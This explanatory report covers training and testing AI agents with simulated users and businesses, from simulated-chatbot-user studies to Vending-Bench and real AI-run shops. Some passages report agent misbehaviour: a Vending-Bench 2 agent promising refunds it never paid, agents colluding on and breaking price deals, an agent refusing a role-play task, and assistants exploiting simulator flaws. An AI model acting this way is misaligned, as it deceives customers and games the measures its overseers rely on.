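Every copy started as Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba. The practice material came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots. Another language model read each full conversation and summarised what the user wanted, such as a shorter version of a text. This summary became the hidden intent, which the assistant never sees.

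In a practice conversation, the simulated user and the assistant take turns, starting with the user, until the user ends the conversation or has sent five messages, a limit that covers 91% of the WildChat conversations. Two other language models then read the whole exchange along with the intent. Each gives the assistant between 0 and 10 points for meeting the user's need, being useful and being clear. The reward is the average of the two scores.

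The assistant has five conversations from each starting point, and training compares their scores. If they earn 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9 points, the average is 7.4, so the assistant becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the conversations that earned 8 and 9, and less likely to write what it wrote in the other three. A full run took about 300 steps of 320 conversations each, or about 96,000 conversations. Real people would be hard to use in place of the simulator, because nobody can have the same conversation five times without remembering the earlier ones.

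Suh and colleagues built their four main simulators from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The basic role-player receives the intent and instructions to act like a user who makes little effort and sometimes gets things wrong, and it writes every user message. Another version opens with a real WildChat user's message and writes the later ones. A more elaborate version also gets a randomly chosen personality, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. All five conversations from one starting point share a personality, because otherwise training would reward the assistant for being assigned an easy user.

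The fine-tuned simulator also opens with a real message, but it was first trained on 268,636 WildChat conversations to predict what the user would write next and when they would stop. It usually stops when the real user did, whereas role-players almost never end a conversation.

### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues asked each participant to produce a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with an assistant's help. Participants picked a topic from a list so they could choose something familiar. At each turn they saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose the better one and explained why. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply for at least five turns. At least 90 people judged each pair of assistants.

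| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the basic role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Ties count as half a win. Practice with the basic role-player therefore made no difference that people could reliably notice, while practice with the fine-tuned simulator gave a clear but modest improvement. Participants often described the better assistant as more natural and more aware of what they had said earlier, though some found its replies too long. Carroll and colleagues found a similar result in the game Overcooked, where training with a partner modelled on recordings of people prepared an agent for real players better than self-play did.

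The study measures the quality of single replies better than the ability to lead a conversation. Both assistants always continued from the same history, so neither could steer the conversation its own way for long. A clarifying question had to look better than a finished draft immediately, even if the answer would have led to a better draft two turns later. The participants also wanted the assistant to succeed and had nothing to hide from it, unlike a purchasing manager bargaining over a price.

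### Larger simulators

Human studies are expensive, so Suh and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks from real WildChat conversations that they had kept out of training. The assistant reads a conversation and writes the next reply. Three language models not used in training check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements made for that task.

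| Simulated user in training | Size of the simulator | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-player | 14 billion | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real openings | 14 billion | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with real openings and personalities | 14 billion | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| The same, newer model | 14 billion | 57.5% | 60.0% |
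| The same, newer model | 32 billion | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 7 billion | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 14 billion | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 32 billion | 64.8% | 75.0% |

Making the role-players more realistic improved the assistants trained with them, but even the best role-player produced a weaker assistant than the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator. The choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing, where the share of requirements met was 12.9 percentage points higher for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator than for the one trained with the basic role-player. It made no significant difference in mathematics or programming, where success depends mostly on getting the right answer.

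The assistant trained with the largest fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter version 56.8% of the time. A larger model learns the human messages more accurately. Before fine-tuning, predicting a user's next word, or piece of a word, was about as hard for the 14-billion-parameter model as choosing among 7.4 equally likely options. After fine-tuning, the figure was 4.2 for that model and 4.0 for the 32-billion-parameter one. A role-player has no human messages to learn from, so a larger one may write more fluently but not necessarily more like real users.

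Suh and colleagues conclude that enlarging the role-player brings no significant gain. That is true of their comparison with the original role-player, but the assistant trained with the newer 32-billion-parameter model beat the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family 53.3% of the time (interval 50.6% to 56.0%), so size may bring a small benefit. Fine-tuning a small model is still much cheaper than relying on a large one to act like a user, provided that suitable conversations exist.

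### Testing with a different simulator

Suh and colleagues tested every assistant with every simulator to find out whether an assistant had merely learned the habits of one simulated user. One simulator, which no assistant had trained with, was fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer chatbots. The table shows the judges' average scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with real openings | Trained with real openings and personalities | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
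|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player, real openings and personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because some simulated users are easier to please than others. In the first row, the assistant trained with the basic role-player and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator score almost the same, at 88.5 and 88.7. A developer who tested only with the basic role-player would see no reason to prefer either. With the fine-tuned simulator as the test user, the same two assistants are 9.6 points apart, and people preferred the one that scored higher.

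The gap also widens as a conversation goes on. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the one trained on role-play with real openings. When the test user was a role-player, conversations of any length were about equally easy for both. When it was the fine-tuned simulator, both did worse in longer conversations, but the role-play assistant's scores fell much faster. Its training had not prepared it for the vague and incomplete follow-ups that real users send, and each poor answer took the conversation further from those it had trained on. In the human study, the better assistant's lead also tended to grow from turn to turn, though there were too few judgements per turn to be sure.

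Testing with a second simulator is cheap and ranked these assistants correctly, but it was a poor guide to how much they improved. Training with the basic role-player raised the score with the fine-tuned simulator by 12 points, from 60.9 to 72.9, but people saw no improvement. The same two judges scored the assistants in training and in this test, so part of the 12-point gain may come from the assistants learning what those judges score highly.

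Common measures of realism are even less reliable. Suh and colleagues compared messages from their simulators and from real users on nine features. Assistants were generally better when trained with simulators that matched people in message length, meaning and when they stopped. Matching average word length or use of capital letters had no clear relation to the assistant's quality. A developer who picked a simulator by an overall resemblance score could therefore pick the wrong one.

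### CollabLLM and the case for role-play

In 2025, Wu, Galley and colleagues presented CollabLLM, which trained an assistant to collaborate over several turns by practising with a role-playing simulator. Its user study found gains, a better result than Suh and colleagues later got with role-play. The difference is surprising because Suh and colleagues took their role-player's instructions, the judges' scoring guide and the plan of their human study from CollabLLM.

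The opening messages may explain part of this result. Participants in the study by Suh and colleagues tried two trained assistants, and only the one trained on role-play had been trained with invented openings. On WildBench, switching only the openings to real ones raised the share of requirements met from 53.6% to 56.6%, which is 3.0 of the 7.9 points between the basic role-player and the fine-tuned simulator. Participants never tried an assistant trained on role-play with real openings, and they might have preferred it to the untrained one.

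The task is a less likely explanation for the weak result, since Suh and colleagues ran their test with people on writing tasks, where WildBench showed the largest differences between simulators. The base model could matter more. They repeated the WildBench comparison with an assistant half the size and the simulators ranked in the same order, but they didn't try a larger assistant. A more capable assistant might learn something useful even from an unrealistic simulated user, or it might become better at exploiting that simulated user's habits.

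Two projects can also share a scoring guide but use the scores differently. Suh and colleagues gave one score to the whole conversation, so a good question in the second reply and a clumsy answer in the fourth received the same credit. UserRL (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a method for training agents with simulated users, avoids this by crediting each reply with the rewards that follow it. With the settings in *MIMESIS*, the reply one turn before a reward gets 80% of its value, and the reply two turns before gets 64%. An assistant trained this way has more reason to ask a question now that will improve its answer later.

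The two results may also be closer than they look. The interval for the role-play assistant reaches 54.9%, so people's judgments are compatible with a small improvement, and the assistant did improve slightly on WildBench. The experiment by Suh and colleagues is good evidence that a more human simulator trains a better assistant, but weaker evidence that training with role-play doesn't help. To settle the question, researchers would have to train one assistant under both projects' conditions, changing the reward, the openings and the base model one at a time, and have the same people judge the results.

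### Learning from what users were thinking

Conversation logs show what users typed but not why. *MIMESIS*, from Meta, tries to supply the missing reasons. Its simulator, a 9-billion-parameter model, first trained on 21.2 million examples from 62 collections to predict users' messages. It then trained on 2,155 conversations from ThoughtTrace (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose users had reported why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. From these reports, it learned to write a private thought before each message.

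The users' reports helped partly because training on messages alone had taught the model to stop reasoning. Its accuracy on one role-play test fell from 60.7% to 25.7% after that training, but reached 63.0% when the training also included the reports. Such reports could also help a model learn incentives, because they provide evidence about motives that behaviour alone can't, although a purchasing manager would have more reason than a chatbot user to hide her motives.

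The Meta researchers also wanted the simulator to be difficult in the ways that people are. They had GPT-5.6 search the ThoughtTrace conversations for behaviour that makes an assistant's work harder, and sort it into 13 kinds. The most common by far was judging an answer by a standard that the user had never mentioned. Others included adding requirements once the work was under way and leaving the assistant's questions unanswered. The simulator then practised these behaviours in customer-service scenarios and earned a reward of

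(2*e* + 1.5*p* + *n* + 0.5*c*)/5,

where *e* is how clearly it showed the assigned behaviour, *p* is how well it chose the moment, *n* is how natural it sounded and *c* is how well it kept to the facts of the scenario. If it announced that it was about to be frustrated instead of acting frustrated, it lost half the reward. At the start of this training, it did so in 41% of conversations. A third of the scenarios called for no difficult behaviour, so that the simulator would also learn to be cooperative.

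The simulator can still exaggerate a user's traits. In one task, a customer who dislikes sharing personal information wants to exchange a lamp. The real participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave both. The simulator refused to identify itself and asked for a transfer. A selling agent that practised on simulated managers who refused in this way might stop asking about budgets, even though a real manager would have answered after a short explanation.

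### Eight environments and no people

To test whether the MIMESIS simulator trains better agents, the researchers trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model with it and another with GPT-5.5 playing the user. They used eight environments from UserRL, five for training and testing and three for testing only. Nine other models played the user in the tests. Averaged over these nine, the agent trained with MIMESIS scored 29.5 and the one trained with GPT-5.5 scored 26.1.

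Those overall scores are hard to interpret because the environments use different scales and the scores are not simple averages of the eight results. The next table shows each environment's average score across the nine simulated users. The persuasion average leaves out Claude Opus 5, which refused to play the person being persuaded.

| Environment | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with the MIMESIS simulator | The same, with coaching |
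|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelGym | 6.4 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| TurtleGym | 18.2 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 31.3 |
| FunctionGym | 1.0 | 6.3 | 20.5 | 17.0 |
| TauGym (customer service) | 2.4 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| PersuadeGym | 44.0 | 34.6 | 43.7 | 45.0 |
| IntentionGym (testing only) | 174.6 | 164.9 | 192.9 | 185.0 |
| TelepathyGym (testing only) | 39.0 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 61.8 |
| SearchGym (testing only) | 32.6 | 46.2 | 49.4 | 51.5 |

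The MIMESIS simulator's advantage over GPT-5.5 is large in three environments and small or absent in the other five. It is 1.5 points in customer service, the closest of the eight to the tests with real people described earlier. In persuasion, training with GPT-5.5 left the agent worse at persuading other simulated users than it was without training, and training with the MIMESIS simulator only returned it to its untrained level. These results should worry anyone who wants to train a sales agent.

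The last column shows the effect of a coaching method that uses the simulator's private thoughts. After a conversation, another language model is given one of the agent's replies, the simulated user's thoughts about it and the user's next message, and writes a short note on how the agent could have done better. A copy of the agent then recalculates the probability of each word in the original reply with the note added to its input. Training reinforces each word according to how much the note raises its probability. A word gets a weight of 0.97 if its probability doubles, 0.5 if it stays the same and 0.03 if it halves. The agent receives no notes when it later talks to real users.

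Unlike a single score, coaching gives the agent a reason for each success or failure. Suppose the agent offers a simulated purchasing manager a discount and she writes that she will think about it. Her simulated thought might be that finance has frozen spending, so the coach could advise the agent to ask about timing before offering a discount. But the simulator made up that thought. If real managers who write "I'll think about it" have usually found a cheaper supplier, the coach will repeatedly give the agent a convincing explanation based on the wrong motive.

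No agent in these experiments talked to a real person. The nine simulated test users came from several companies and research groups, so the agent probably hadn't just learned one simulator's habits. But the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with the basic role-player also improved with every other simulator they tried, and real people didn't prefer it to the untrained one. The evidence for the MIMESIS simulator is therefore like the evidence Suh and colleagues had before their human study.

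### A figure that appears twice

In one of its main comparisons, MIMESIS tests whether simulated customers are as hard to serve as real ones. It reports that an agent using GPT-5.5 succeeds with 63.6% of real customers in the test τ-bench, but 82.4–84.4% of the time when three leading general models play the customer. With simulators trained for the role, the success rate came within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with real customers.

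Zhou, Sun and colleagues' comparison with 451 people gave the same 63.6%, but for an agent using the older GPT-5.2. MIMESIS cites that study and describes no new conversations with people, and its figures for how closely groups of people agree with one another also match the earlier ones. The 63.6% success rate with people most likely belongs to the older agent, although two agents could have the same rate.

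If so, the gap of about 20 points may be partly due to GPT-5.5 being a better agent than GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.2, the highest success rate with any simulated customer was 77.8%, which is 14.2 points above the 63.6% with real customers. This also casts doubt on the claim that the MIMESIS simulator is the best calibrated, meaning that agents succeed about as often with it as with people. A better agent should succeed with more than 63.6% of real customers, so a simulator that keeps its success rate near 63.6% might be too difficult. A few hundred conversations between people and the GPT-5.5 agent would settle the matter.

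### Human data, collected once

The most successful simulators in these studies still needed human data. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned their simulator on 268,636 human conversations, nearly three times the 96,000 simulated conversations in a training run. If they had trained only one assistant, they would have used more human conversations to build the simulator than the simulator replaced.

The saving comes from using the same collection for all 16 training runs, which produced about 1.5 million simulated conversations. Participants in the human study took a median of 78 seconds to write a message, so each run's 96,000 conversations, at five messages each, would take people about 10,400 hours. At the study's rate of $15 an hour, that would cost $156,000 per run and $2.5 million for all 16, without counting the time to read the replies. WildChat's users, by contrast, had talked to a chatbot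 for their own reasons. Li and colleagues describe another simulator, built by training a model on the user's side of 384,000 existing conversations.

Developers could also train an assistant directly on the human conversations, so it matters how much the simulator adds. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant this way, without any simulated user. It read real conversations partway and wrote the next reply, and the same judges scored it. On WildBench, this assistant met 61.0% of the requirements, compared with 61.5% for the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and neither won significantly more often. Both beat every assistant trained with 14-billion-parameter role-players.

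WildBench favours the direct method because both use a single reply to a fixed conversation. When the two assistants held whole conversations with the five simulators, the one trained with a simulated user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. People didn't compare the two assistants, so the only evidence that simulation adds anything to the human data behind it comes from simulated users. The benefit should be greater for a selling agent, because its early messages determine what happens later.

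Reuse also has limits, because a simulator trained on WildChat, where people ask a chatbot for help, would learn little about how managers bargain. Suh and colleagues note that their simulator would have trouble even with the long instructions of a customer-service test. A seller would need records of real negotiations, which are harder to obtain, and perhaps buyers' reports of what they were thinking. The 2,155 conversations from ThoughtTrace suggest that a fairly small number of such reports can be enough if the model has already learned from many ordinary messages.

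### When the simulator goes stale

A simulator fine-tuned on WildChat has learned how people responded to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. As a new assistant trains, it starts to write things that those chatbots never wrote. The simulator then has to extrapolate how a person would react, and training favours replies that score well because the simulator's predictions are wrong.

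The assistant trained with the original simulator scored 82.5 with that simulator and 82.8 with the extra one, which was fine-tuned on later conversations. This is some evidence that the assistant had not become dependent on how people wrote to the older chatbots. But the users behind the newer simulator had never talked to this assistant either, so both simulators could be wrong about how people would respond to the same unfamiliar replies.

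As a remedy, Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a turn or two, as some other methods already do. However, the assistant then can't learn moves whose benefits take longer to appear, such as asking several questions before it proposes anything. They also suggest using simulators that can indicate when their output is uncertain, so that training can give less weight to those conversations.

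Neither method gives the simulator data on how people react to something new. To get that data, developers have to release the assistant to some real users, record what happens and train the simulator again. Suppose the selling agent finds that simulated managers love renting machine parts instead of buying them, though no salesperson in the old emails offered rentals. Before training the agent further on that idea, its developers could have it offer rentals to a few dozen real customers and add their answers to the simulator's data. They would have to repeat this for each new tactic the agent found, but could keep using the old emails for everything else.

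## Groups and organisations: incentive maps, simulated players and a real shop

A simulator fine-tuned on WildChat can learn from one user how another will write, because thousands of people ask a chatbot for similar things. Companies are harder to learn from because there is only one of each. If the selling agent's first letter to this manager's boss backfires, the agent can't find out whether it would have worked a month later. Records from other companies are a rough guide because their people and rules are different.

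The members of a company also want different things, and their wishes may not combine into a consistent preference. Suppose the manager, her boss and the head of finance choose among three suppliers by majority vote, and rank them as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Cheapest | Fastest | Allows late payment |
| Boss | Fastest | Allows late payment | Cheapest |
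| Finance | Allows late payment | Cheapest | Fastest |

Two of the three prefer the cheapest supplier to the fastest, two prefer the fastest to the one that allows late payment, and two prefer the one that allows late payment to the cheapest. Economists call this a Condorcet cycle. If the group compares two suppliers and then compares the winner with the third, the supplier considered last always wins. An agent that saw only the decision might conclude that the company cares most about late payment, when that supplier won because it was considered last.

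An organisation's written rules can also differ from what it rewards or punishes. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI agent manages. The agent dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it first needed a reminder of the lateness policy, which it had written and then forgotten. A newcomer who had read the policy would have expected a penalty much sooner, but from watching the shop they might have concluded that lateness went unpunished.

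The facts that explain such differences are often confidential. The selling agent could learn a lot from the manager's annual review, the finance department's cash position and the emails between them, but a customer has good reason not to share these with a supplier.

### Mapping incentives from documents

Public documents are much easier to get. In *Modeling incentives at scale using LLMs* (2023), Bruno Marnette, Philipp Zahn and a co-author proposed using language models to read these documents in bulk and work out who wants what. Marnette belonged to the AI Objectives Institute and Zahn to MetaGov, both non-profits. The three argued that historians, journalists and lawmakers already analyse incentives by hand, but a small team can cover only a few of the people and organisations involved.

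The documents would depend on the subject. For a student of the French Revolution, they would be historical texts and records about the monarchy, clergy, peasants and others. A language model would first list the people and organisations in each document and match them to Wikipedia pages, so that a company that appears under two names is counted once. Marnette and colleagues had already built this part. The model would then answer questions about each person or organisation, such as what they say they want, what they seem to pursue, what they fear and what they are able to do.

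Next, the program would group similar answers into a fixed list of goals and have the model read the documents again with that list. The result would be a grid with a row for each person or organisation and a column for each goal. Each cell would contain quotations from sources which claim that that person or organisation supports or opposes that goal. A second grid would record who influences whom, such as a major shareholder who influences a company. A third would connect goal *A* to goal *B* if *B* is considerably more likely when *A* happens (*P*(*B* | *A*) is well above *P*(*B*)).

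For the manufacturing company, the grid's row for finance and column for late payment might contain a sentence from the annual report about conserving cash. But the manager probably has no Wikipedia page, and no public document records that savings count in her performance review. The influence grid would show that her boss outranks her, but not that he relies on her judgement. The method is therefore better suited to governments and large companies, whose motives many outsiders write about.

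An agent also couldn't practise on a grid of quotations, because quotations don't show how likely a refusal is. In a second phase, the language models would estimate probabilities and payoffs, and could turn the grid into a game whose players choose the actions that serve their goals. Marnette and colleagues expected these estimates to be less neutral than the quotations, because the models would have to reduce conflicting sources to a single number. They planned to release only the quotations when the estimates seemed unreliable.

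Users would check the models by rating how plausible the incentives seemed, and experts and paid participants would verify samples of statements. Plausibility is a weak test, because a false story that everyone believes would pass it. The proposal's better idea was to track over time whether forecasts based on the models came true.

Marnette and colleagues acknowledged that the available documents could bias the model, and that people might change their behaviour once others could see their incentives, or act out what the model predicted. They also acknowledged that propagandists might use the model, but argued that the victims of propaganda would benefit most, because a state-sponsored troll farm could already read all the sources. This argument is not entirely convincing, because the project was motivated by the expense of combining so many sources by hand. A reader added that every prompt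 would need its own set of test questions, and that detecting small improvements could take hundreds or thousands of them.

The plan was to do case studies in 2024 and release a free tool by the end of that year. In February 2026, Marnette's LessWrong page still listed only the proposal and one comment, though the work may have continued elsewhere. The proposal contains no evidence that this kind of incentive map predicts what an organisation will do.

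### A rule for sharing money, put to a vote

One way around the shortage of examples is to study a group simple enough to copy thousands of times. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) did this with groups of four people playing an investment game for money.

In each of ten rounds, every player receives some coins and decides how many to put into a shared fund. One player always gets 10 coins, and the other three each get the same amount, between 2 and 10. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. If a player has *e* coins, contributes *c* and gets *y* back from the fund, the round leaves them with

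*e* − *c* + *y*.

Under equal shares, a player who contributes one coin gets back only 1.6/4 = 0.4, although the group gains 0.6. Each player therefore does best by contributing nothing, and in the first experiment, with 756 people, contributions under this rule fell over time. The table shows how much players would get back in one round under three possible rules if the richer player contributes 5 of their 10 coins and each of the others contributes all 4 of theirs.

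| Player | Contribution | Equal shares | In proportion to coins contributed | In proportion to the share of one's coins contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer player | 5 of 10 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| Each other player | 4 of 4 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 7.8 |

The researchers wanted a rule that a majority would prefer to all of these. To find one, they first trained neural networks to imitate the players, using 4,809 recorded games from earlier trials. Each network saw what everyone had contributed and received, and predicted what one player would do next. A formula then decided how the simulated players voted. If *r* is the total a player gets back under a rule, divided by the number of coins they receive each round, the chance of voting for rule *A* over rule *B* is

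1/(1 + exp(−1.4(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ))).

For example, a player with 4 coins a round who gets back 60 coins under *A* and 56 under *B* has *r* values of 15 and 14, and votes for *A* 80% of the time.

Reinforcement learning then adjusted the rule to win as many simulated votes as possible. Training took 10,000 steps of 1,024 games each, about 10 million games in total, far more than real people could have played. Some of the rules tried in training paid out in ways that no human player had experienced, so the simulated players' reactions to them were guesses. Koster and colleagues therefore tested the rule on new people, added the results to the data and trained again.

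The final rule was similar to the one in the last column of the table, but players who contributed less than about half of their coins got almost nothing back. New groups then played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival, in varying order, and voted between the two. The vote determined the chance of playing further paid rounds under each rule.

| Rival | People in the experiment | Votes for the trained rule |
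|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2,508 across the first three rivals | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the share of one's coins contributed | | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on selfish simulated players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 63.3% |

All five differences were statistically significant. The human referees had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote, but they didn't reward poorer players enough for contributing most of what they had. When inequality between players was greatest, the trained rule no longer led its strongest rival. It received 47.4% of the votes in that case, which is not significantly different from half.

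The fourth row of the table shows the value of human data. Its simulated players adjusted their contributions to earn as much as possible instead of imitating people, although they voted by the same formula as the others. The resulting rule gave most of the money to the three poorer players, who had the most votes. But real players with 10 coins then stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. When all players started equally rich, the two trained rules were about equally popular, so selfish simulated players were good enough. As in Diplomacy, human data mattered most when people's responses depended on more than their immediate gain.

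This is a clear case of transfer from simulated groups to real ones, but the experiment avoided most of what makes a company difficult. The players could only choose a number, everyone saw all the contributions and payments, and the session took less than half an hour. A purchasing department has years to find ways around a rule, and its members can do much more than contribute or hold back. The experiment also had a consistent winner to look for, since the researchers found no Condorcet cycles when simulated players voted between pairs of simple rules. Koster and colleagues warn that a rule designed to win votes can sacrifice a minority to the majority.

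### A simulated vending machine

A business that an agent runs for months is closer to a real organisation. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), who founded the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, had language models manage a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets prices. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using information about real wholesalers from the web.

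A formula simulates the customers. For each product, GPT-4o sets a usual price, a usual number of sales and a price elasticity, which determines how much sales fall when the price rises. If a drink usually sells ten cans a day at $2 and its elasticity is −1.5, raising the price by 10% reduces sales by 15%, to 8.5 cans. The program then adjusts this number for the weekday, season, weather and range of products, and adds random variation. The simulated customers can't ask for a discount, complain or tell their colleagues about a mistake.

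Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. This figure included unsold stock, and little of it was cash. Only one of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini ended with more than the original $500 in hand. Results varied widely. In its worst run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated orders as delivered before they had arrived, sold nothing, decided to close the business and tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee.

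### Customers who bargain

Andon Labs and Anthropic then let a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money. Employees talked the agent, named Claudius, into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. The cubes became popular, and Claudius sold them at a loss. It also ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish drink that cost $15 online.

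One employee asked why Claudius offered a discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives results for seven real machines in the offices of AI companies and similar businesses. They had over 500 users and more than $14,000 in sales, but none of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly intervened. One agent offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer took $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. An agent also offered anything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck.

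A price elasticity can't represent these customers, because they were deciding more than whether a drink was worth $2. They had nothing to lose by asking for an absurd discount, and getting one was funny as well as profitable. Many of them worked on AI and wanted to find the agent's weaknesses. Andon Labs acknowledges that this makes its tests less realistic, so such a shop might lose less money in an ordinary office.

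Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports much better results. The shop used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, along with better tools and two more agents, one acting as chief executive and one making merchandise. Loss-making weeks became rare. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

The chief executive was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. When Claudius asked to be lenient with a customer, the chief executive agreed about eight times as often as it refused. The two ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses.

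Staff kept finding new ways to exploit the agents. An engineer nearly got a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. Another employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for the same name for the chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that a colleague had won the job.

Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system. According to Futurism, that shop started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and was soon ruined. The reporters had talked it into giving away its entire stock (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

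### The latest results

Andon Labs has since made the simulation harder, partly because of what happened in the real shops. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports final balances of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000.

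Some of the winner's money came from promising a customer a refund and not paying it. This is profitable in any simulation where cheated customers don't buy less afterwards or warn others, so the score may reward behaviour that would damage a real shop.

In another version, several agents run competing machines and can email one another, so an agent's competitors can respond to its strategy. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a contest with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

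The real experiment has grown too. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes Andon Market, the San Francisco shop whose manager forgot its lateness policy. Andon Labs gave the agent, Luna, a $100,000 budget, two employees and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna forecast a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely.

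By April 2026 the shop had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg. Luna calculated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, and rent alone is about $250 a day. In September, Slashdot pointed to a reporter who had visited the shop and found no customers and continuing losses.

| Business | Customers | Model | Result |
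|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | A formula | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Net worth rose from $500 to $2,218 on average |
| Project Vend, phase one | Anthropic staff | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money |
| Seven office machines | Staff at AI and similar companies | Six models | Over $14,000 in sales, no meaningful profit |
| Project Vend, phase two | Anthropic staff | Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 | Few weeks with losses |
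| Vending-Bench 2 | Simulated, with refund demands | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 after a simulated year |
| Andon Market | The public | A Claude model | Still losing money in September 2026 |

These results show that a good score with customers who can't bargain is poor evidence of how a model will do with customers who can. They don't measure the sim-to-real gap, because the models, costs and amount of human help differ from row to row, and Andon Market may be failing because of its rent and choice of goods rather than because customers exploit Luna. The results also don't test training in simulation, since Anthropic hadn't trained Claudius to run a shop.

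### Other simulated companies

Researchers have built many more simulated businesses since 2025. *AutoVend* (2026) simulates vending machines at several sites. It lists StoreBench and Merchant-Bench, which each simulate one online shop, and Business Arena, which simulates a shop that sells across borders. RetailBench simulates a supermarket, and E-Commerce Bench simulates up to four online shops that share a warehouse. These simulations score agents mainly on the business's financial performance over time.

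No established evidence shows that a high score in any of these simulations predicts profit in a matching real business. The closest is the loose comparison between Vending-Bench and Project Vend. These simulations also put the agent in charge of the company, whereas the selling agent needs a simulated customer company whose manager, boss and finance department want different things and hide some of what they want.

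### When buyers learn the rule

An accurate simulator can become inaccurate because of how its developers use it. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made this criticism, now called the Lucas critique, of the models that governments used to choose economic policies. Economists had built the models from people's reactions to earlier policies and assumed that people would react the same way to a new one. But people act on what they expect to happen, and a new policy changes what they expect.

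Suppose the selling agent's employer charges $100 for a part that costs it $60, and its regular customers order 100 parts a month. The employer has cut the price to $90 for a month a few times without warning. Each time, it received 50 extra orders from companies that buy one part a quarter from the cheapest seller. A simulator fitted to these records predicts 100 orders in a normal month and 150 in a discount month. The agent is allowed one discount month a quarter, and it learns to always choose the quarter's last month.

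After a few quarters, the regular customers notice. They used to place 200 orders in the first two months, and they now hold back 80 of those until the discount.

| Each quarter | Orders at $100 | Orders at $90 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounts | 300 | 0 | $12,000 |
| Discount rule, as simulated | 200 | 150 | $12,500 |
| Discount rule, once customers wait | 120 | 230 | $11,700 |

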